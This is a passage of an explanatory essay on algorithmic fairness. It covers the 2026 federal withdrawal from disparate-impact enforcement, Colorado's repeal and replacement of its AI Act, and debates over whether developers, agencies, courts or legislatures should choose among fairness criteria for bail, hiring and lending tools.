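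Part of that opinion concerns the last step of a disparate-impact case, in which a worker can win by identifying a less harmful alternative. The Office of Legal Counsel would require the alternative to be equally effective, taking into account its cost and other burdens, and would normally defer to the employer's judgment if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable". Applied to a dispute like the one over Upstart's Model 2, this standard would favour the company, because the company and its monitor both had reasonable arguments about how much accuracy the alternative lost. Similar arguments can be made about most alternatives to a statistical model.

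Other agencies followed. The Transportation Department said on 10 June that it was rescinding its rules against unintended disparate impact, as Insurance Journal's *USDOT Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reported. In July, the federal personnel office, OPM, removed the 1978 selection guidelines from its hiring regulations, but it still requires federal hiring practices to be job-related and based on a sound job analysis.

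The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law and some credit law, announced on 7 August that it would no longer pursue disparate-impact claims. Compliance Alliance's *FTC Ditches ‘Disparate Impact’* (2026) reproduces the two reasons that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, gave. One was the constitutional argument about pressure on businesses, and the other was that the FTC "never had authority to impose disparate-impact liability". The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to "discriminate against" applicants, and the FTC does not read those words as covering unequal effects alone. Consumer Finance Monitor notes that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which also regulates lenders, used similar reasoning when it amended its credit regulation in April.

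The FTC also changed settlements it had reached with three car-dealership businesses during the Biden administration so that it would no longer monitor or enforce them. Penalties the businesses had already paid will stand, according to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

The FTC adopted the new policy by two votes to none. Trump had fired its two Democratic members in March 2025, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a president may remove FTC commissioners over policy differences. Congress had designed the commission to have members from both parties and some independence from the president. Without that independence, a new president can quickly change which claims the agency brings.

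In October, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). That month it also sent the White House its proposal to rescind the 1978 selection guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. When the agency first announced that plan, it gave "very little information" about its rationale, according to the law firm Seyfarth. By then, the Office of Legal Counsel had supplied one, objecting that the guidelines require elaborate studies to justify tests that the office would presume to be lawful.

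### What remains of the law

Former EEOC leaders, including Burrows, published a rebuttal on 1 July. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarizes their arguments:

- Since 1964, Title VII has banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, so it was never only about motive.
- The Justice Department relies heavily on Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and neglects the majority's own solution to the conflict between the two bans.
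- *Callais* concerned deliberate use of race in drawing electoral districts, and gives no basis for narrowing employment law.
- The Justice Department offers no evidence that the established reading pressures employers to make decisions based on race.

The textual argument is strong, especially because Congress expressly added disparate impact to the statute in 1991. The last argument goes too far, because New Haven did discard its exam results out of fear of liability. One city, however, does not show how common such pressure is. The third argument is the least certain. Elections and jobs raise different constitutional issues, but *Callais* shows that the present Supreme Court is willing to treat a ban on discriminatory results as mainly a way to detect intentional discrimination.

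Workers and state agencies can still bring cases because Title VII has not changed and the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out. The National Law Review reports that some states have strengthened or expressly recognized disparate-impact liability in response to the federal withdrawal.

The conflict may have become worse for cautious employers. Rejected applicants can still sue over unequal results, while the federal government may now treat a change made to reduce that inequality as intentional discrimination. A well-documented, job-related test is still the safest protection against both, but the EEOC plans to withdraw its guidance on how to document one.

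Private lawsuits also can't fully replace a public agency. A rejected applicant rarely knows how often an employer's software rejected other people, and Burrows warns that sometimes even the employer can't adequately explain why an automated system rejected someone. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC also plans to end the annual report on the makeup of employers' workforces in the coming year. The report doesn't show who applied or who failed a test, but it can help identify employers worth investigating.

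The law on credit is less clear, because the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau deny that the statute covers disparate impact. The FTC cites *Loper Bright* to support its reading, but under that decision a court does not have to defer to the FTC's new interpretation either.

*The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, by the advocacy group Free Press, accuses the FTC of upending long-standing civil rights protections. The administration would reply that it is protecting a more basic right to equal treatment. Either way, the executive has given one of Title VII's two bans priority over the other without asking Congress to amend the statute, and a later president could reverse that priority just as quickly.

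### Colorado passes a law and replaces it

In May 2024, Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive law on artificial intelligence. The law required businesses to use reasonable care to avoid "algorithmic discrimination" in high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. It also required impact assessments and risk-management programmes, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains. The law defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact, but it did not specify how to measure either one, so it did not settle whether a company should choose equal error rates or calibration.

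Governor Jared Polis signed the law despite "reservations", and attempts to amend it failed in the regular session of 2025. In a special session that year, legislators postponed the law until 30 June 2026.

In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law, arguing, among other things, that it was unconstitutionally vague and violated equal protection. On 24 April, the federal government moved to join the suit. This was the federal government's first intervention in a case against a state's AI regulations, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

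The Justice Department made two equal-protection arguments against Colorado's AI Act. It argued that requiring companies to prevent even unintentional disparate impact "compels discrimination" (quoted in Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). It also objected to the law's exemption for some uses of AI meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

The first argument depends on how a court would have read the word "unlawful". If a company only had to avoid impact that other laws already banned, it could have kept a tool with unequal results by justifying the tool. The new duty would then have added little pressure to adjust results by race. The pressure would have been much greater if the law required companies to remove any large gap. The exemption was harder to defend, because it favoured some uses of race over others based on their purpose.

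The legislature acted without waiting for a court to settle these questions. On 14 May 2026, Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the 2024 law. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a bipartisan legislative committee had recommended the changes amid concern about overregulation and federal efforts to override state AI laws. The lawsuit may have added to the pressure, but state officials had wanted to revise the law long before xAI sued.

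The new law covers automated tools that companies use to make "consequential decisions". DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and CFO Dive reports that it removes every reference to the term. The law also drops the impact assessments. The remaining requirements are mostly procedural, including notice to consumers and human review of decisions. EPIC, a privacy organization, criticizes the loss of "important safety and testing requirements" in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

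This change avoids the fairness conflict by no longer requiring AI companies in particular to prevent unequal results. Title VII and Colorado's general discrimination laws still apply to decisions made with software, but companies have less reason to look for disparities in advance. Human review of individual cases is a poor way to find them, because a reviewer who sees one rejected applicant at a time cannot tell whether the tool wrongly rejects one group twice as often as another.

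Federal criticism of Colorado's old AI law and xAI's lawsuit against it both continued after the legislature replaced the law. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that a federal proposal against state AI rules in July still specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. In October, Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, wrote that xAI's case was continuing and that enforcement was suspended.

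Colorado's legislature left many details of the new law to the state's attorney general, who published draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the US Chamber of Commerce wants at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, its representative Crenshaw (2026) also objects that the attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" without defining them or making the promise binding. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

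## Who should make the choice?

Developers, agencies, courts and legislatures have all settled conflicts of this kind, and each has its defenders. Some of the arguments are about who knows enough to choose well, and others are about who has the right to choose for other people. The two kinds of argument can favor different decision-makers, because the people who best understand a scoring tool are rarely the people it scores or their elected representatives.

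### Developers and the "fair enough" rule

Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), in *Fair-Enough AI*, imagine a state court system choosing between three tools that estimate how dangerous a defendant would be if released before trial. Option A is fairly accurate, but more likely to overstate the risk for black and male defendants. Option B makes mistakes equally often for every group, but makes slightly more of them overall. Option C is as accurate as A and, like B, makes mistakes equally often for every group, but needs more sensitive personal data.

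Official guidance does not tell the court which aim should take priority. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, for example, promised people protection from biased systems, protection from inaccurate ones, and control over their personal data, but did not rank these aims. Yet officials still criticize whichever shortfall they notice. In the Blueprint's first example of a discriminatory algorithm, a lender quoted a higher price to a graduate of Howard University, a historically black college, than to an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. The lender was Upstart, and the evidence came from three fictional applicants. Bambauer and Zarsky ask whether the charge would stand if Howard graduates paid the same as graduates of the University of Idaho, a mostly white college whose students have similar entry grades and career prospects, a question the Blueprint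 does not address.

A company in this position can't know in advance what will count as a violation. Bambauer and Zarsky therefore propose that where no statute, regulation or precedent sets the priority, almost any conscientious and well-considered trade-off should count as "fair enough". The developer must first fix every defect that it can fix without making something else significantly worse. Here are some invented figures for the three tools and a fourth:

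| | Wrong predictions | Gap in false positive rates | Sensitive data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10 points | Little |
| B | 32% | None | Little |
| C | 30% | None | A lot |
| D | 33% | 10 points | Little |

D fails because A makes fewer mistakes with the same gap and data. The court may pick any of the others if it has thought about the choice. B would make 20 more mistakes than A for every 1,000 defendants, and under the rule, the court decides whether that is too many.

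A real tool that resembles D used patients' past health costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients had received less treatment than equally sick white patients, so the tool underestimated how ill they were and steered care away from them. A better measure of illness could have reduced the bias without any obvious sacrifice.

The rule would therefore exclude some choices, probably including Rotterdam's, since the city never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. But Amsterdam's choice of measure would pass, and so might Upstart's refusal to give up accuracy, because both followed long deliberation. Under the rule, a careful choice can pass whether it was made for the public or for the company. A vendor that competes on accuracy has a reason to build Option A, and the defendants who bear Option A's errors are not the vendor's customers.

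Bambauer and Zarsky can answer that a legislature may override the developer at any time. That is a good reason not to punish companies for violating a priority that nobody had set, but a weaker reason for a court system to accept whatever its supplier prefers, because the court system is part of the government and could set the priority before buying anything. Letting developers choose by default might also reduce the pressure on legislators to act.

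### What experts can settle

An agency has no product to sell, and it can compare many tools, watch the results and correct its mistakes. Western Australia's electricity penalties changed three times in five weeks, far faster than a legislature could have acted.

But agencies are not always the experts. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, point out that many government bodies cannot build or maintain a prediction system, so they buy one from a company that wants to keep its method secret. Once the system is in place, the company can charge a high price for updates. An agency that cannot pay may go on using predictions based on conditions that no longer exist.

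Even a well-staffed agency cannot determine through research which error matters more. The statistician Richard Berk, whom Bambauer and Zarsky quote, wrote that statisticians and computer scientists "can document the tradeoffs" but that stakeholders must balance them through legal and legislative procedures. The 1989 committee on job tests was wrong to describe its preference as having scientific grounds.

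When people disagree about aims, frequent revision may only mean that the rule changes with each election. If the software switches off a power plant that should have stayed on, nearly everyone agrees that this was a mistake. But when the EEOC stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, supporters saw a correction and opponents saw an abandonment of the law.

### What courts can find out

Courts can protect people whose interests the majority is willing to sacrifice, because someone wrongly denied bail or a job can get a hearing without majority support.

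Software could make this protection stronger. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a court can examine the human choices behind a tool much more easily than a manager's mind. Those choices are the outcome to predict, the data the tool may use, and the way the developer trains it. Suppose an employer trains its hiring tool to predict attendance, the tool rejects many women, and the employer says it values attendance above everything else. The plaintiff can check that claim against years of the firm's performance reviews and promotions. An outside expert can also train a new tool from the same starting point. If the new tool predicts much better, the firm may have tampered with its own or built it carelessly.

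All of this requires records, so Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to make firms keep their training data and the other components. They concede that the cost could be large, but note that after the 2008 financial crisis Congress required firms to keep records of every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market.

Better evidence helps a court find a hidden motive or a needless defect, but the court can't use it to decide whether an honest developer was wrong to put equal predictive values ahead of equal error rates. A judge who decides that question sets the priority after the tool has been used on people, which gives the developer no notice. Judges may also set different priorities. If one court holds a lender liable because its error rates differ between groups, and another because its predictive values differ, the lender may face a conflict that no statute created.

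### Legislatures and the people affected

A legislature can set a priority in advance, apply it to everyone and answer for it at the next election. It can also rule out a certain prediction altogether. The Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, forbids health insurers to use existing illnesses in setting prices and terms, although these help predict what a patient will cost. Healthy people therefore pay more so that sick people can pay less. Bambauer and Zarsky call this "pooling" and suggest considering it, along with lotteries and queues, before anyone builds a tool. Congress traded accuracy for equality here, with identifiable losers, so legislators can make such choices, though they often prefer to avoid them.

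A legislature can write separate rules for separate uses, as it did for health insurance, limited mainly by its time and attention. This responds to the usual objection that one rule won't suit every setting. For example, a law requiring equal false negative rates might make sense for cancer screening, where a missed case can be fatal, but much less sense for bail. Bambauer and Zarsky add to the objection that the value of a strict rule depends on how people rank the aims and on how well humans do the same job, and that for most uses there is no consensus on either.

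Wong (2020), in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that choosing a fairness measure is primarily a political decision, though also a technical one. Each measure favours some people over others, as the COMPAS dispute showed. Wong concludes that the people affected should have a say, directly or indirectly. Private firms are a particular concern because they answer directly to shareholders but only indirectly to everyone else.

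Wong adapts a framework that Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for health care, where there is also too little money to meet every reasonable claim. It sets four conditions:

1. Decision makers publish their choice and their reasons. Wong adds that they must explain in plain language who gains and who loses.
2. The reasons must be ones that people looking for fair terms of cooperation could accept.
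3. People can challenge the decision, and new evidence can change it.
4. Public regulation ensures that the first three conditions are met, including by private firms.

For the second condition, Wong draws on a stricter version by the philosopher Gabriele Badano, which favours the option most acceptable to the people who find it least acceptable. Suppose three groups of equal size rate their complaints from 0 to 10. Under one rule the ratings are 9, 1 and 1, and under another they are 5, 5 and 4. The first rule has the lower total, 11 against 14, but Badano's version favours the second because its worst complaint is 5 rather than 9. Badano's version therefore stops a majority from imposing a heavy loss on a few people for a small gain to everyone else.

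Someone still has to measure the complaints, which is as hard as setting penalty weights. A person jailed for no good reason has a strong complaint, and so does a person attacked by a defendant whom the court wrongly released. The framework does not rank these complaints. The attack victim is also hard to consult, since nobody knows beforehand who it will be.

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich argues that this wider participation is not required for legitimacy, partly duplicates existing institutions, creates moral blind spots of its own, and takes resources, which leads to injustices. Himmelreich would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reply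 that eight common arguments against democratizing AI are misconceptions, though they accept that it may have drawbacks.

Amsterdam's experience is a problem for both sides. Benefit recipients took part but achieved little, because they had no power to stop the project. But the elected council, which should have made extra participation unnecessary, had even less influence. This supports Himmelreich's remedy more than the claim that existing institutions are already adequate. Wong's conditions are also closer to this remedy than the word "democratizing" suggests, because they mostly regulate how officials and companies reach decisions and don't require a public vote on error rates.

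### Do people agree on a criterion?

If the public clearly preferred one criterion, a legislature could simply adopt it. Experiments have not found such a preference.

Galen Harrison and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models*, asked 502 online workers to compare pairs of models for deciding bail. In each pair, one model was equal across races in one respect and unequal in another, and the other was the reverse. Participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy. But no preference was overwhelming, and for every trade-off a sizeable share of people felt strongly on each side. The workers were divided among several comparisons, so each result rests on far fewer than 502 people.

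Other experiments seem to favour other criteria. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), Megha Srivastava, Hoda Heidari and Andreas Krause tested which definition best matched people's choices about predictions of crime and skin cancer. Equal selection rates matched best in both settings, even after the researchers explained the alternatives. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2019), Nripsuta Saxena and colleagues asked people how to divide loan money between two applicants with different repayment rates. The most popular answer was to divide it in proportion to those rates. The researchers call this "calibrated fairness", but it is a rule for dividing money between individuals and differs from calibration within groups.

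These results don't contradict one another, because the tasks were different. But a legislator could cite the first to support equal false positive rates, the second to support equal selection rates, and the third to support rewarding each applicant's own record. Answers that depend this much on the question are a poor basis for a permanent rule. Online workers also aren't a representative sample of the public, let alone the people a bail tool will score.

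Even if every individual had a firm ranking, the public might not. Suppose voters split into three equal groups:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Equal error rates | Equal predictive values | Equal selection rates |
| Group 2 | Equal predictive values | Equal selection rates | Equal error rates |
| Group 3 | Equal selection rates | Equal error rates | Equal predictive values |

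Two-thirds prefer equal error rates to equal predictive values, two-thirds prefer equal predictive values to equal selection rates, and two-thirds prefer equal selection rates to equal error rates. Whichever criterion the legislature adopts, a majority would prefer one specific alternative.

Wong has a different objection to relying on votes. Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2018) let online participants vote on which facts about a person a tool could fairly use, and designed the tool accordingly. Wong replies that this adds up preferences without requiring anyone to give reasons or listen to the people who would be worst affected. Surveys may be more useful for showing which options many people find intolerable than for deciding which option to adopt.

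### Should the choice be visible?

Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt argue in *Tragic Choices* (1978) that societies often hide such decisions from themselves. They call a choice tragic when scarcity forces a society to sacrifice something it claims to value above any price, such as a human life. According to a Kirkus review from the time, most of the book's examples come from medical technology.

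Calabresi and Bobbitt distinguish deciding how much of a scarce good to provide from deciding who receives it. Suppose a government pays for 100 kidney machines when 150 patients need one. It can present the number as an ordinary budget decision and let doctors choose the patients on what look like medical grounds. No official has to announce that the state could have saved 50 more people but spent the money elsewhere. A society may use markets, politics, lotteries or custom to make these choices, but people eventually see which value each method sacrifices, and the society then tries another.

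Concealing the choice has some merit, because openly announcing that a certain number of wrongful detentions is acceptable may offend people whichever number the government picks. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls decisions that provoke such outrage "taboo trade-offs". Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, writes that people cope with tragic choices by pretending that nothing is lost, handing the choice to someone else, or making it and living with the responsibility. Machines make it easier to hand the choice over, and Danaher thinks we should sometimes welcome this, even if it leaves nobody fully responsible.

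Kleinberg and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that a developer has to specify what a tool should predict and can then calculate how much of one aim is lost by pursuing another. They demonstrated this by simulating admissions with data on 4,274 white and 469 black American students who had attended four-year colleges. They kept the share of admitted students with a college grade average below 2.75 at 14 per cent.

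| How the algorithm treated race | Share of admitted students who were black |
|---|---|
| Ignored it | 7% |
| Adjusted the data so that both groups had the same averages | 11% |
| Used it to predict grades | 19% |

The algorithm that ignored race misjudged some strong black applicants, because school results predicted college grades differently for black and white students. Kleinberg and colleagues are clear that no calculation shows how far a college should lower its expected grades for diversity. Calculation also can't show what the law should allow. In 2023, the Supreme Court largely ended the use of race in American college admissions, so the third method would now be very hard to defend. But people can use the figures to see what may be lost under that ruling by this measure, and a supporter can still think the ruling is worth the loss.

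Measuring a trade-off sometimes shows that it is smaller than people thought. In a study of bail in New York, some of the same researchers estimated that with better predictions the city could in principle jail 42 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime.

The case for hiding a choice is weakest where the people harmed cannot detect the harm. A patient who gets no kidney machine knows it, but a defendant cannot tell that the false positive rate is twice as high for one race as for another unless someone publishes it. Secrecy also may not lead to lasting acceptance. The Employment Service used percentiles by race for years while few people understood them, and Congress banned them soon after they became widely known.

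Seeing the faults of only one option can also distort a decision. Amsterdam dropped a model it had tested and returned to caseworkers, for whom nobody had set a limit on bias. Bambauer and Zarsky argue that anyone who wants to ban a tool as unfair should first check whether the human system has the same fault. They think AI has exposed disagreements that had long sat in "a polite, dusty stalemate". Publishing the caseworkers' error rates beside the model's would not end those disagreements, but it would keep the city from choosing caseworkers just because their mistakes are harder to count.

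### Dividing the work

Several institutions could share the choice. A legislature could rank the aims, an agency could turn the ranking into numbers and publish them, and courts could check that the agency had followed the statute.

Bail shows how this might work. Suppose the legislature decides that detaining someone who would not have reoffended is three times as bad as releasing someone who does reoffend. For a defendant whose risk of reoffending is p, the expected harm is 3 × (1 − p) from detention and p from release. Detention does less harm only if

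p > 3 × (1 − p), which means p > 75 per cent.

Legislators can debate in ordinary language how much worse one mistake is than the other. That ratio sets the cutoff, which might otherwise look like a technical setting. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the cutoff would be 50 per cent. The agency could then check that the scores are calibrated, publish how many people in each group the tool misclassifies, and replace the tool when a better one appears, without changing the ratio.

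However, a single cutoff will usually leave error rates unequal when base rates differ. If the law also limits the gap in false positive rates to five points and forbids separate cutoffs by race, there may be no useful tool that complies. The legislature would need to say whether the ratio or the limit on the gap gives way. Otherwise, the agency would again be choosing between the aims.

The rules for American food aid and Australian electricity already divide the work in roughly this way, and each set has a weakness. Congress ranked the rules on food aid, but in 2025 the dispute shifted to the size of the shortage. Australia's electricity rules leave most of the ranking to the grid operator. A legislature that wants to keep control has to do more than list its aims. It could, for instance, require the agency to report when two priorities switch order, whether because the numbers changed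 or because the facts changed while the numbers stayed the same. In the welfare office, a higher minimum payment caused a switch of the second kind.

Bambauer and Zarsky suggest another way to divide responsibility for uses that nobody yet understands well. The government would shield a developer from some legal risks in return for unusual openness about how its tool works. Utah has a "learning lab" like this, in which officials and companies work out good practice together. The arrangement seems reasonable for a tool that sorts grant applications, but it is harder to justify for bail, because defendants would bear the errors of an experiment they had not agreed to join.

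Dividing the work lets each party blame another. A legislator can point to the agency's numbers, the agency to the statute, and the developer to both. Publishing which body set each number and why would make it harder to shift blame.
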